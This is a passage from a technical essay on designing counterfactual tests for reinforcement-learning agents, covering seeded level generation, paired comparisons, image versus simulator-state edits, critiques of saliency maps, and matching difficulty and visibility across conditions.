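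Stored levels stay the same when the generator is later changed. They take little space in a gridworld, since 1,000 mazes of 13 by 13 squares need about 169 kilobytes at one byte per square. In a richer game, the file must record everything that matters, including the enemies' routes and the graphics, and the tester has to write code to load it.

Patching is usually best for an agent already trained on a published game, because the game stays the same. Named draws are better for a new environment, where the tester will want to make many kinds of edit.

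### Comparing records and images

An automatic check on every test level can catch mistakes that looking at a few screenshots would miss:

```
for seed in test_seeds:
    a = generate(seed)
    b = generate(seed)
    c = generate(seed, goal=a.goal)      # null edit
    d = generate(seed, goal=new_goal)    # real edit

    assert record(a) == record(b) == record(c)
    assert changed_fields(a, d) == {"goal"}
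    assert changed_pixels(a, d) are near the old or new goal
```

Comparing `a` with `b` shows whether the generator is repeatable. The Dungeon Crawl developers wrote a test like this, which builds a dungeon, lists its pre-designed areas, then builds it again and compares the lists. The test exposed a great deal of hidden program state that could affect a level.

The null edit sets the goal's position to its current value, so any difference in the outcome must come from misaligned random numbers. Buffalo and colleagues suggest the same test for epidemics, using a placebo vaccine that adds a random draw but protects nobody. A fault may appear only when the goal really moves, so the check also compares `a` with `d`.

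The record and the image can disagree in two ways. If the record lists a new goal position but no pixels have changed, the program has probably not redrawn the image. If the record differs only in the goal but pixels have changed all over the screen, the record may leave out a variable such as the background.

The original and edited levels should come from the same machine and the same build of the game. The Dungeon Crawl developers found that one seed could give different dungeons on different devices because of small differences in rounding, the order in which files were listed, or the order in which parts of a sum were evaluated. *Procgen Benchmark* recommends keeping the exact software version fixed.

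### Procgen's level seed during generation and play

A Procgen user chooses a range of seeds with two options, `start_level` for the lowest seed and `num_levels` for how many to use. To get a particular level, the user sets `start_level` to that level's seed and `num_levels` to 1. Leckofunny noted in *Selecting seeds during training* that switching to another chosen seed means closing and recreating the environment, because the reset command does not accept a seed. PyTorch's wrapper for Procgen passes on the game's `level_seed`, so the user can record it for every episode.

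The seed also matters after the level is built. Cobbe and colleagues describe all 16 games as deterministic and note that the enemies in Chaser make pseudorandom decisions conditioned on the level seed. The same seed and actions therefore produce the same episode in the unmodified game.

The shard theory team's *procgen-tools*, written to study the maze agents of Langosco and colleagues, gives a closer view. It decodes the maze game's saved bytes into named fields, including the states of three random number generators:

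| Field | Probable use |
|---|---|
| `level_seed_rand_gen` | choosing the seed of the next level |
| `rand_gen` | building the level and random events in play |
| `asset_rand_gen` | making graphics |

Another field, `step_rand_int`, appears to hold a random number that the game draws at each step. The uses in the table are inferences from the field names, but a tester can check whether play draws from `rand_gen` by exporting the record at the start of an episode and again a few steps later. If `rand_gen` has changed, it does. An edit that makes the level generator draw one more number from `rand_gen` could then alter random events in play, even if the rest of the level looked the same.

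Patching avoids that problem. With procgen-tools, the tester can move the cheese in Maze by editing the decoded record, then load the record back into the game and redraw the image. This leaves the generators' states unchanged. The raw saved bytes do not allow this kind of edit. The software's developers warn that it lacks tests and proper documentation.

### When enemies depend on the goal

Suppose a generator places a guard a random distance to the left of the goal. In one level, the goal is in column 60 and the guard is 5 columns away, in column 55. If the tester moves the goal to column 30, they must decide whether the guard stays in column 55 or moves with the goal to column 25.

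The method of editing can determine where the guard ends up without the tester noticing. If she sets the goal's position before the generator places the guard, the guard goes to column 25, but if she moves the goal in the finished level, the guard stays in column 55.

| Goal | Guard | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 55 | original level |
| 30 | 25 | goal moves and guard follows |
| 30 | 55 | goal moves alone |
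| 60 | 25 | guard moves alone |

If the guard moves with the goal, the test shows how the agent would have behaved if the generator had put the goal in column 30. In the causal framework that Buffalo and colleagues use, an intervention replaces the rule for one variable and leaves the other rules in force, so the generator still places the guard near the goal. Keeping the guard in column 55 is a second intervention because it also replaces the rule for the guard's position.

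The guard should stay in place when the goal moves if the question is which of the two the agent follows. The goal and the guard were confounded in training, so an agent might find the goal by heading for the guard. It would still do well if both moved together, but would go to the wrong place if only one did. The last two arrangements therefore distinguish following the goal from following the guard. They are also unlike anything the agent met in training, so some failures may come from unfamiliarity. Running all four arrangements lets the tester compare the effect of moving each object alone with the effect of moving both.

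Walls can depend on the goal in the same way. If a generator places the goal and then carves a path to it, moving the goal but keeping the old walls could make it unreachable. The tester then has to let the generator carve a path to the new position, or use only levels in which that position is already reachable.

### The same level or fresh levels

A tester can make a *counterfactual contrast* by comparing each level with an edited copy of itself, or an *interventional contrast* by generating a fresh set of levels for each setting of the variable and comparing the sets.

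Let *u* stand for all the random numbers behind a level, and let $Y_x(u)$ be 1 if the agent touches the goal when the tester gives the variable the setting *x*, and 0 otherwise. With 0 for the original setting and 1 for the new one, the two contrasts are

$$\text{counterfactual: } Y_1(u)-Y_0(u), \qquad \text{interventional: } \mathbb{E}[Y_1(U)]-\mathbb{E}[Y_0(U)].$$

The counterfactual contrast gives the effect of the edit in one level, while the interventional contrast gives its average effect over all the levels the generator can make. Averaging counterfactual contrasts over randomly chosen levels estimates that average, but averaging them over levels in which the agent had failed gives the effect only for levels like those.

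Pairs can also reveal differences that the average hides. In this invented example, two agents each play 100 levels and their edited copies.

| Agent touches the goal in | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| both versions | 50 | 30 |
| the original only | 30 | 50 |
| the edited copy only | 0 | 20 |
| neither version | 20 | 0 |

Both agents succeed in 80 original levels and 50 edited ones, so testing them on fresh levels would show about the same 30-point drop for each. Comparing each level with its edited version shows that the edit hurt Agent A in 30 levels and never helped it, but hurt Agent B in 50 and helped it in 20. The tester can look at what those 20 levels have in common.

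Buffalo and colleagues sort simulated infections in the same way, into those that happen with or without a vaccine, those the vaccine prevents, and those that never happen.

Fresh levels are the better choice when "the same level" has no clear meaning. A 5-by-5 maze and a 25-by-25 maze have too little in common to count as two versions of one maze. *C-Procgen* makes fresh sets easy to produce because users can set over 200 parameters across the 16 games, such as map size or the number of sections in a platform game, and change them between episodes without creating a new environment. Reusing a seed with a different number of sections would probably shift many of the later random draws, producing a new level rather than an edited copy.

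Selecting ordinary levels that happen to have the desired feature does not estimate either contrast. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* treats a seeded generator as a set of factors whose values a random process sets, and those values may be related. In Procgen's Maze, for example, levels with the cheese three squares from the corner include an unusually large share of small mazes, so an agent may do well in them because the mazes are small. Setting the distance directly in a random sample of mazes leaves the mix of sizes unchanged.

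### Why pairing makes a comparison more precise

Simulation researchers call giving two versions of a simulation the same random inputs *common random numbers*. According to *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers* (2024), the practice goes back to the 1950s, when many simulated systems were simple enough that reusing the seed completely matched the random inputs of the two versions. In more complicated simulations, the programmer has to match the random draw for each decision by each simulated individual at each time.

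For *M* pairs of levels, let $\widehat\Delta$ be the average difference between the edited and original results. Buffalo and colleagues give its variance as

$$\frac{\sigma_0^2+\sigma_1^2-2\sigma_{01}}{M}.$$

Here $\sigma_0^2$ and $\sigma_1^2$ are the variances of the original and edited results, and $\sigma_{01}$ is their covariance. The covariance is positive if the agent tends to succeed in both versions of a level or fail in both. It is zero if the two settings use independent fresh levels. For both agents in the example, $\sigma_0^2$ is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 and $\sigma_1^2$ is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. With 100 fresh levels for each setting, the standard error of the estimated drop is √(0.41/100), or 6.4 percentage points.

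Agent A succeeds in both versions of half the levels, so its covariance is 0.5 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.1, and pairing reduces its standard error to √(0.21/100), or 4.6 points. Agent B's covariance is 0.3 − 0.4 = −0.1, so pairing raises its standard error to 7.8 points. Pairing usually helps, because a level full of chasms is hard wherever the goal is, but the tester should calculate the covariance from the results rather than assume it is positive.

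### When the agent takes a different path

An edited level matches its original most closely at the first step. After that, the agent may act differently in the two versions, and random events may stop matching.

Some of the differences between the original and edited versions come from the agent's random choices. Suppose the agent goes left with probability 0.2 and right with probability 0.8 in the original, and the edit changes these to 0.3 and 0.7. If the tester draws the two actions independently, they differ 38 per cent of the time (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.3). If she instead draws one random number between 0 and 1 for both versions, and the agent goes left whenever that number is below its probability of going left, the actions differ only when the number falls between 0.2 and 0.3, or 10 per cent of the time. With a shared number, the agent also takes the same action in both versions wherever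 the edit leaves the probabilities unchanged.

The game's random events can also depend on what the agent does. *Pokemon Red via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that the player's button presses influence the Game Boy's random number generator. Two episodes that start in the same state can produce different wild encounters if a single button press differs.

Separate streams for each enemy are not always enough either. Suppose an enemy draws a random turn only while the player is nearby. If the agent passes it at steps 40 and 60 in the original but only at step 60 in the edited level, the enemy uses its second number at step 60 in one version and its first in the other. Adding the time step to the name of the draw fixes this:

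```
turn = draw(seed, "enemy_turn", (enemy_id, t))
```

Now the enemy gets the same number at step 60 in both versions, whatever happened before. Without `t`, it would get the same number at every step and always turn the same way.

Random numbers sometimes need to be indexed by something other than time. For example, a trap might fire at random when the agent steps on it, and the agent might first reach it at step 40 in the original level and step 45 in the edited one. Indexing by time gives the trap a different number in each level, while indexing by visit gives it the same number on the first visit in both. Buffalo and colleagues discuss a similar choice for a patient who sees a different healthcare worker in two simulated versions of a clinic, where the random number can be assigned to the appointment or to that particular patient and worker. They argue that software can't make this choice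 automatically, because the choice defines what counts as the same event.

Once two paths differ, even perfectly matched random numbers can have different effects. The same enemy turn may kill an agent standing beside it but not affect one that has already gone past. The covariance therefore tends to shrink as the paths separate, so pairing helps more with an early measurement, such as which way the agent turns at the first junction, than with the final score.

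## Editing the image or editing the simulator state

When a tester moves the goal in a generated level, the agent can respond only because the game draws a new picture. The tester could instead leave the level alone and change the picture. The simulator holds a latent state $s_t$ at time *t*. A drawing routine *F* turns that state into an image, the agent's policy turns the image into an action, and the game's rules *T* turn the state and the action into the next state:

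$$o_t=F(s_t),\qquad a_t=\pi(o_t),\qquad s_{t+1}=T(s_t,a_t).$$

An image edit changes $o_t$ after the game has drawn it. The agent may act differently, but the game still applies its rules to the real state and draws the next image from it. The edit therefore lasts one frame unless the tester repeats it. If a tester paints a hole in Breakout's wall of bricks, the ball will bounce off bricks that the agent can't see.

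A state edit changes the simulator state $s_t$. The game draws the altered state and anything else that depends on it, and applies its rules to that state. If the tester deletes the bricks, the agent sees a hole and the ball goes through it.

Editing the image and editing the simulator state are equivalent when a feature affects only how the scene is drawn. If the rules don't depend on a coin's colour, recolouring the coin in every frame gives the same game as changing its colour in the state. Other state edits may not change the image. *A Plausible Future Is Not a Causal Future* (2026) describes simulated scenes in which deleting, moving or resizing an object changes the first image, but changing its mass does not. An agent that received only that image could not respond to the new mass.

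### Saliency maps and the claims drawn from them

Researchers often automate small image edits to produce a *saliency map*, a picture that highlights the regions that most influence a network's output. One method blurs each small region in turn and records how much the output changes. Another covers whole objects with the background colour. A third uses the network's gradients to calculate how sensitive the output is to each pixel.

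Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, reviewed what researchers had concluded from saliency maps. They found 46 claims about agents' behaviour in 11 of the 90 papers they surveyed. In all 46, the researchers took the highlighted region to be what the agent was focusing on, and in 40 they went on to explain the agent's behaviour. Only three claims had further experimental support.

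One of those three concerned a Ms. Pac-Man agent that seemed to have memorised positions. The researchers added a pellet next to a path from training, and the agent followed its old path without collecting the pellet. By contrast, another claim was that an agent in the submarine game Seaquest had noticed a diver but mistaken it for an enemy. Atrey and colleagues point out that it is unclear what observation could disprove this.

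Practice has changed slowly. Saliency maps were one of the two most common ways of explaining actions in the 54 works covered by *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025). Only five methods showed an altered state in which the agent would have acted differently. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that researchers typically make maps for one agent in a few situations and interpret them by eye.

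Researchers also usually have no correct answer to compare a map with, because nobody knows exactly how the network works. In *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026) built a system where the answer is known. They rebuilt the Atari console so that gradients can pass through it, and their versions exactly reproduce the memory and screen of 64 games. Researchers can use them to check whether a gradient-based method correctly traces a pixel back to the memory or joystick input that produced it. A method that passes this test may still fail on a trained agent, because the test only covers a machine whose workings are known.

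### Distortion, semantics-preserving and fat-hand interventions

Atrey and colleagues sort interventions by what they change. A *semantic concept* here is something a person would recognise in the picture, such as "a tunnel through the bricks".

| Intervention | Pixels | Game state | Concept of interest | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| distortion | change | same | same | adding noise too faint for people to notice |
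| semantics-preserving | change | change | same | reflecting the scene across a line of symmetry |
| fat-hand | change | change | change | teleporting the player |

In causal modelling, a "fat-hand" intervention is one that accidentally changes something relevant besides its target. Whether an edit is fat-handed depends on the claim being tested. For example, moving a tunnel sideways preserves the concept "there is a tunnel" but changes "the tunnel is above the paddle", so the edit can be suitable for testing one claim and fat-handed for another.

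Most saliency methods make distortions, such as a blurred patch. The game could never draw the resulting images, so the network's response to them may not reflect how it normally behaves. Erasing a key from the picture doesn't fit neatly into any row of the table, because the picture no longer shows a key but the simulator state still contains one.

### A tunnel that lost its saliency

Atrey and colleagues tested three claims by editing the game state in Toybox. The first was that a Breakout agent aims at tunnels. In one frame, the saliency map was bright around a gap in the bricks, which seemed to support the claim. When they shifted the bricks sideways, the region around the tunnel became less salient if the tunnel moved left and more salient if it moved right. Since the paddle was on the right, they also moved the ball and paddle to the far left along with the bricks, but the original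 pattern still did not reappear around the tunnel.

An agent that aims at tunnels should respond to one wherever it is, so if the map shows what influences the agent, the bright region should move with the tunnel. The region did not move with it, which counts against the claim that the agent aims at tunnels. The original brightness seems to have depended on the location, so it was not good evidence that the agent recognises tunnels in general.

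The argument assumes that the tunnel matters to the agent's next action in both frames. Even an agent that seeks tunnels may sometimes have only one sensible move, such as rushing to save the ball, and the tunnel would then have little influence. The argument also assumes that the agent has one general way of recognising tunnels. A network may learn to aim at tunnels on the right, where its play usually creates them, without learning to do so on the left. Atrey and colleagues therefore conclude only that the hypothesis does not hold for *all possible* tunnels.

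### The score and the enemies in Amidar

The second claim was about the score displayed in Amidar, which was often as salient as the player. Atrey and colleagues suspected that the agent used the score as a guide to its route. They changed the displayed score in four ways:

- resetting it to 0 every 5 to 20 steps
- replacing it with a random number from 1 to 200 every 5 to 20 steps
- fixing it at a number from 0 to 200 for the whole game
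- starting it at 3,000 and lowering it by 1 to 20 at every step.

The results are averages of 50 runs over the first 1,000 steps. All four edits reduced the agent's reward to some degree, typically because it died early. The agent therefore depended on the displayed score, probably because the game is deterministic and the score had always shown how far along its usual route it was. But the score's saliency followed nearly the same course as in the unedited game, so the saliency maps gave little sign that the agent was playing much worse.

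For the object-masking maps, the correlation between the change in reward and the change in saliency ranged from 0.041 to 0.274. Even the highest correlation accounts for less than 8 per cent of the variation. Three of the four correlations have very small p-values, but these appear to come from treating 1,000 consecutive steps as independent measurements, which exaggerates the evidence.

This result also weakens the argument about Breakout. If an agent's behaviour can change greatly while its saliency map stays the same, a change in the map is not reliable evidence about behaviour either. The Breakout test shows that the map did not support the tunnel claim, but refuting the claim itself requires looking at where the agent sends the ball, as Foley and colleagues did with their nearly finished tunnels.

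The third claim was that the Amidar agent watches for nearby enemies to avoid them. Over 1,000 frames of ordinary play, one of the five enemies was somewhat more salient when it was closer (r = −0.275). When Atrey and colleagues repositioned the enemies, the correlation for that enemy was only −0.028, and none of the five correlations was statistically significant. Judging from the p-values, most enemies had only about 130 measurements, so a weak effect is still possible.

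Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for suggesting hypotheses but do not by themselves explain an agent's behaviour. They tested one type of agent on two games, so their results show that the maps can be misleading but not how often.

### What image edits do well

Atrey and colleagues acknowledge that they could have made all their Breakout edits by changing pixels. Unlike state edits, image edits can make what the agent sees differ from the simulator's actual state, and they work even when nobody can change the simulator. They are also well suited to testing a single decision. The tester gives the same network an original and an edited image and compares the probability of each action. Because the game does not continue after the edit, the simulator cannot produce a later frame that contradicts it.

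A grey patch used to mask a coin may look like a new obstacle, so it is better to fill the space, in every frame the agent receives, with whatever the game would have drawn behind the coin. Repeated edits are also a problem for agents with memory, which may learn from or react to earlier edits. Recolouring is usually simpler than masking, and a tester can change one colour channel at a time, for example to check whether an agent finds a yellow line by its red or its green component.

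The same approach works when the observation is a list of symbols. Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026), in *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, trained an agent in Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft in which collecting a diamond requires an iron pickaxe. They varied whether the diamond and the pickaxe were present, keeping everything else the same, and recorded the critic's estimate of future reward for each of the four combinations. The estimate was highest with both present in 95.61 per cent of cases, compared with 25 per cent if the order were random, so the critic had evidently learned more than that diamonds are good.

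They also swapped the inventories of early and late frames. In 89.1 per cent of pairs, the late inventory lowered the critic's estimate in both frames. Each achievement earns its main reward only once, so little reward is normally left when the inventory is full. The critic had learned to use a full inventory as a sign of low remaining reward. As in CoinRun, measuring the effect on the agent's actions would require a separate test.

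An unchanged action does not prove that the agent missed the edit. In *Reading Right, Acting Wrong*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) asked fast language-model systems factual questions about a situation and, separately, what to do next. Among the six most accurate systems, 73 to 85 per cent of wrong actions came in situations where the system had answered every factual question correctly. A game-playing agent could likewise detect that a coin has disappeared without changing its next move.

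### Erasing objects from camera images

Image edits are often the only practical option for recorded video. In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) studied driving models that output a reason and then a planned path. They used a diffusion model to erase the object named in the reason, such as a stopped truck, from every camera frame. They chose software that also removes shadows and reflections, and discarded cases in which traces remained, such as the red glare of an erased car's taillights.

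The models stopped mentioning the erased objects, but their planned paths did not always match their new reasons. In one case, a model trained with reinforcement learning changed its stated plan from nudging right to nudging left, while its path stayed about the same. However, the models still received the car's recent motion from the original drive. If the car had already begun to steer around the truck, that movement remained in the input after the truck was erased and could help explain the unchanged path. Editing the simulator state early enough would have changed the motion too.

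Manalu and colleagues also measured how far each model's path moved when they blanked all the cameras. This comparison is useful because a small response to a missing truck means little if the model hardly responds to losing all its images.

There is some evidence that edited images can be used to predict what happens after a real change. In *Predictive Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025) edited robot camera images to show 12 changes, such as different lighting or a person standing nearby. They predicted the robots' success rates from how unfamiliar the edited images were to the network, then made the real changes and ran more than 500 trials. The predictions were off by an average of 0.10 for one policy and 0.19 for the other, on a scale from 0 to 1. These robots had learned by imitation. The method predicts lost competence, so it would not detect a robot that skilfully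 pursues the wrong object.

The robots had several cameras, and Majumdar and colleagues edited each view separately, which can make the views inconsistent. *SceneForge* (2026) avoids this by, in effect, editing the state instead of the images. It removes the object from a three-dimensional model of the scene, then re-renders every view with the background and lighting updated.

### Pictures in which the agent would act differently

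A tester can also choose an action and have a generative model draw a similar frame in which the agent should take it, instead of choosing an edit and watching what the agent does. Olson, Khanna and colleagues (2021) did this for Atari agents in *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*. One network compresses a frame while discarding information about which action the agent would take. A second network redraws the frame from the compressed version and the agent's action probabilities. Shifting those probabilities towards the chosen action produces an altered frame.

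Olson and colleagues asked 30 people to rate how realistic Space Invaders frames looked on a scale from 1 to 6. Generated frames averaged 4.00 and real ones 4.97. They then trained a flawed agent whose own ship was masked out of its input. It scored about as well as a normal agent, and only 17 of the 30 people could pick it out from videos. After seeing generated frames for both agents, 27 could. The ship never moved in the frames generated for the flawed agent, which was a clue that the agent could not see it. But Olson and colleagues had also used a stronger setting for the flawed agent to make the changes more visible, so the differences between the two sets of frames were partly due to the setting.

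People found the frames helpful, but the agents often did not respond to them as intended. In *GANterfactual-RL*, Huber, Demmler and colleagues (2023) fed generated frames back to five agents. Frames from the earlier method produced the intended action in 17 to 28 per cent of cases, not much better than choosing at random among the five or six actions. Frames from their own method, which trains the generator more directly on the agent's choices, did so in 46 to 70 per cent.

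The agents normally receive four successive frames, but Huber and colleagues gave them four copies of the generated frame. This removed all signs of motion, which may have caused some of the failures. The generated frames also did not isolate a change to one variable. In Pac-Man, even the better method changed between 27 and 55 per cent of pixel values on average, though many of these changes must have been slight. Some generated frames show impossible game states, such as one from Olson and colleagues with two player submarines.

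In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict backwards in time and used it to draw what the world should have looked like for the agent to choose a given action. In a study with 70 people, these pictures helped participants identify which object someone had moved, blocked or removed. A tester can check any such picture by making the same change in the simulator and seeing whether the agent takes the predicted action.

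### Erasing a key or removing it from the level

Suppose a maze contains one key and one chest, and the agent sees only the current image. The tester can erase the key from the image only, remove it from the level only, do both, or do neither. These four conditions are shown here with invented results from 100 levels each.

| Key in the level | Key in the picture | How to make it | Agent reaches the key's square | Agent opens the chest |
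|---|---|---|---|---|
| present | seen | leave the game alone | 92 | 90 |
| present | unseen | erase the key from every image | 30 | 28 |
| absent | seen | remove the key, then paint it into every image | 91 | 0 |
| absent | unseen | remove the key and let the game redraw | 29 | 0 |

**Present and seen.** This is the ordinary game. The 90 opened chests show that the agent can find a key and use it.

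When the key is present but unseen, visits to its square fall from 92 to 30, so the agent usually needs to see the key to go there. If visits had stayed near 92, the agent would be following something else, such as a fixed route. When the agent does run into the invisible key, it picks the key up and usually opens the chest. This works only if the tester leaves the inventory display unchanged.

When the key is painted into the image but absent from the simulator state, the agent goes to it almost as often as to a real key, so the key's appearance is enough to attract it. Touching the painted key does nothing, and the agent may stay beside it for the rest of the episode. To find out whether the agent would then try the chest, a tester should stop painting the key once the agent touches it.

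The **absent and unseen** condition shows where the agent goes when there is no key to find. In most of the 29 visits to the empty square, the square was on the agent's route. If the agent heads straight for the chest, the chest attracts it even without a key.

Seeing the key raises the number of visits by 62 on average, while its physical presence raises it by only 1. The values in the chest column depend on both. The column's two zeros aren't evidence of what the agent was pursuing, because the rules prevent any agent from opening a chest without a key. A tester who removed the key and measured only reward would see reward collapse completely, even though the agent was still trying to do the right thing.

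The second and fourth conditions should start with identical images, as should the first and third. An agent without memory must then have the same action probabilities in both conditions of each pair until it reaches the key's square, where the rules treat the two cases differently. A tester interested only in the first move can therefore use the image edit alone. With access to the simulator, the tester can also subtract the erased image from the redrawn one. Any nonzero pixel in the result is a fault in the erasure.

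## Keeping difficulty, visibility and layout constant

An edit can change one variable as intended and also make a level harder, hide an object from the agent or put one object much nearer than the other. The tester can check for these "fat-hand" side effects before running the agent.

### Comparing difficulty with a solver

In a gridworld, breadth-first search measures path length exactly. It starts at the agent's square and labels each square with its distance, first those one step away, then those two steps away, and so on. Any square left unlabelled is unreachable. A tester who moves the cheese can pair each old position with a new one the same number of steps from the start, or sort levels into narrow bands of path length and compare conditions within each band.

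When the agent has to turn, carry keys and open doors as well as move, measuring a maze's difficulty takes more than counting squares. Guruprasad, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Attributing Agentic Failure in Reasoning Vision-Language Models with Interactive 2D Environments*, built mazes of this kind to test models that take images and text as input. Their solver searches over the agent's square, the direction it faces, what it carries, and which doors and gates are open. A 14 by 14 maze has at most 784 combinations of square and direction. Two keys, two doors and a gate, each with two possible conditions, raise that maximum to 784 × 32 = 25,088 states, which is still a small search.

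They checked all 214 mazes in their pool in four stages:

- An exhaustive search, capped at 500,000 states, confirmed that the agent could reach the goal. The solver also found the smallest number of actions needed.
- The program removed each mechanism, such as a key, and flagged it as decoration if the maze was still solvable.
- Where mechanisms formed a chain, the program confirmed that the agent could not reach one before operating the previous one.
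- The program confirmed that no single interaction with a distractor, such as a wrong key, could make the maze unsolvable.

The second check can also be used in reverse, to select keys that the program flags as decoration. A test for attraction to keys needs such keys, because an agent that collects a necessary key may only be pursuing the goal behind the door. The fourth check can miss cases where two mistakes that are harmless individually together make a maze unsolvable.

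The results from 50 of these mazes show why path length needs matching. Guruprasad and colleagues used regressions to test which maze properties predicted how far a model got, allowing for differences between the three models. Across all the mazes, path length accounted for 17.1 per cent of the variation and the number of gates for 12.2 per cent. Among mazes that needed 45 actions or fewer, path length accounted for only 1.2 per cent and the number of gates for 25.5 per cent. Including the long mazes had partly hidden the effect of the gates.

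In a game with enemies, two routes of equal length can differ greatly in danger. If the enemies follow fixed patterns, the search has to include the time step, because a square that is safe at step 10 may be deadly at step 11. If they move randomly, the solver can calculate the best possible chance *W* of reaching the goal alive from each state *s*:

$$W(s)=\max_a\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,W(s').$$

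*W* is 1 at the goal and 0 once the agent is dead or out of time. The tester can then match conditions on both *W* and path length. A full Procgen platform game has too many states to match on *W*, so the tester has to count the enemies, saws and chasms on each route and rely more on other agents.

### Fresh agents and reference agents

A solver reads the latent state, so its success does not show that a network could learn the task from images. Testers can check this by training new agents on the edited condition, as Witty and colleagues did, but with several training seeds.

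A fresh agent may succeed by learning a skill that the original agent never needed, such as jumping to coins on high ledges.

A *reference agent* helps distinguish a missing skill from a different goal. The tester trains it for as many steps as the original agent, but with coins scattered along the ground, so it learns to seek coins without special practice on ledges. If it also misses the coins on the ledges, the test requires a new skill. If it collects them and the original agent does not, a different goal is a much better explanation than a missing skill.

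### Measuring what the agent can see

Visibility checks should use the exact image that enters the network, after any shrinking or conversion to grey. The tester draws the level with and without the object and subtracts one image from the other:

```
diff = abs(image_with - image_without)
visible = max_over_channels(diff) > 20
pixel_count = sum(visible)
contrast = mean(diff[visible])
```

The threshold of 20, on a scale from 0 to 255, is arbitrary, so several values are worth trying. A pixel count of zero means the object has vanished, as many lines did in the original colour-against-shape test. The tester can exclude levels in which either object has too few visible pixels, then compare the two objects' counts and contrasts in the remaining levels. If one level of an edited pair is excluded, the other has to be excluded too, or the two conditions will contain different mazes.

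Contrast for a person can differ from contrast for the agent. In the Atari study that Blüml and colleagues ran with HackAtari, their own image-based agents received grey images of 84 by 84 pixels. The usual conversion is

$$\text{grey}=0.299R+0.587G+0.114B.$$

In greyscale, a pure red object (R = 255) and a dark green one (G = 130) both become grey 76. People could tell them apart in colour, but the agent receives the same pixel value for both. On a black background, pure yellow has a greyscale contrast of 226 and pure blue only 29.

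In games where the view scrolls, the tester should also count how many steps each object is on screen before the agent has to choose a route. If a coin appears only after the agent has jumped past its platform, the agent sees it too late, however bright it is.

Two objects with equal pixel counts may not be equally easy to recognise. The tester can also train a separate new agent for each object to find that object alone, using the same mazes and positions. If one agent learns much more slowly across several training seeds, its object is probably harder to detect.

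### Two objects at 6 and 14 steps

Suppose a choice test puts a yellow gem 6 steps from the start and a red line 14 steps away, and the agent takes the gem. The agent may prefer yellow, or it may go to whichever object is nearer. Testing more levels where the gem is nearer will not distinguish these explanations.

Trained agents, such as the cheese-seeking mouse, are often far more sensitive to distance than an ideal agent would be. With a discount factor of 0.999, an ideal agent would walk another 8 steps for any object worth at least 0.8 per cent more, because 1/0.999⁸ ≈ 1.008.

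The remedy is to keep the walls and the start and swap the objects:

| Agent | Gem at 6, line at 14 | Line at 6, gem at 14 | Average share for gem |
|---|---|---|---|
| seeks yellow | gem | gem | 100% |
| seeks lines | line | line | 0% |
| takes the nearer object | gem | line | 50% |
| always goes to the farther place | line | gem | 50% |

Swapping the two objects in every level makes each one nearer equally often. Averaging the results over both arrangements then removes the effect of any fixed preference for one place, whether it comes from distance, direction or a habit of following one wall. The tester should still report the results for each arrangement separately, because an agent that always went to the same place and an agent that chose at random would both average 50 per cent.

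Most agents will be less clear-cut. Let *a* be the agent's preference for the gem and *b* its preference for the nearer place, and let *p* be the probability of taking the gem. If the two preferences add on the log-odds scale, then

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=a+b \text{ in the first level},\qquad \ln\frac{p}{1-p}=a-b \text{ in the second}.$$

With *a* = 1 and *b* = 2, the agent takes the gem 95 per cent of the time in the first level and 27 per cent in the second. The average is 61 per cent, compared with 73 per cent if distance had no influence. The average share exceeds 50 per cent exactly when *a* is positive, so it gives the right direction for the preference but understates its strength. Averaging the log-odds instead recovers *a*.

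Swapping two objects' positions does not correct for the objects' own properties, such as a gem's greater brightness, which stay the same in both positions. The swap also fails if one object blocks the way to the other, because the agent then reaches the same location first in both levels.

It is better to place the objects at similar distances and also swap them. The solver can list all pairs of squares that are equally far from the start, and the tester can drop any pair in which one square lies on the only path to the other. The straight-line distances should also be similar, because an agent that works from images may respond to how near an object looks.

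Sometimes the tester needs to change a grid's walls but keep its difficulty the same. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) reflected, rotated and transposed text grids for a language model, and swapped the start with the goal. These changes don't alter the length of the shortest path. They compared the model's moves with those found by A*, a search method that tries promising squares first. In 300 pairs of grids for each change, they found no statistically significant difference on any measure.

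A non-significant result does not prove that two versions are equally hard, so the tester should also report how large a difference the data could have missed. Two versions with equal path lengths can still differ in how much practice the agent has had with the movements they require. For example, reflecting a CoinRun level leaves the route just as long, but the agent now has to run left, which it rarely did in training.

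Arghal and colleagues also built a grid with two equally short routes, one of which contained a useless key. The model picked up the key in 67.3 per cent of trials. It might favour one direction even without the key, so an even split can't be assumed as the baseline. The researchers ran a matching grid without the key, but listed its pickup rate as not applicable. The useful baseline would be how often the model crossed the same square when it was empty. Moving the key to the other route would provide a second check.

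### Variations that people find no harder

Most Atari games have no practical solver, so Blüml and colleagues used people to judge difficulty. They wanted altered games on which people would do at least as well as on the originals. They argued that if agents did worse on those games, greater difficulty could not be the reason.

Participants recruited online each played one of 15 games. They practised on the original version for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15, and then played one altered version for 15. They could earn a bonus of up to £3 for their scores. The paper reports that 160 people completed the study and 128 remained after exclusions, but elsewhere it gives the number remaining as 134. Either figure works out to between eight and nine people per game on average.

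People's average scores were higher in the altered versions of 13 of the 15 games. Most of the agents, which had trained only on the originals, did much worse in the altered versions. IMPALA, a method that trains on many copies of a game in parallel, handled the changes best among the standard image-based agents, but its performance still fell by more than half in 10 games. The table compares it with proximal policy optimization (PPO) and random play. Each cell gives the score on the original game, then the score on the altered one.

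| Game and change | People | PPO | IMPALA | Random play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway: all cars stopped | 18 → 36 | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 | 0 → 0.5 |
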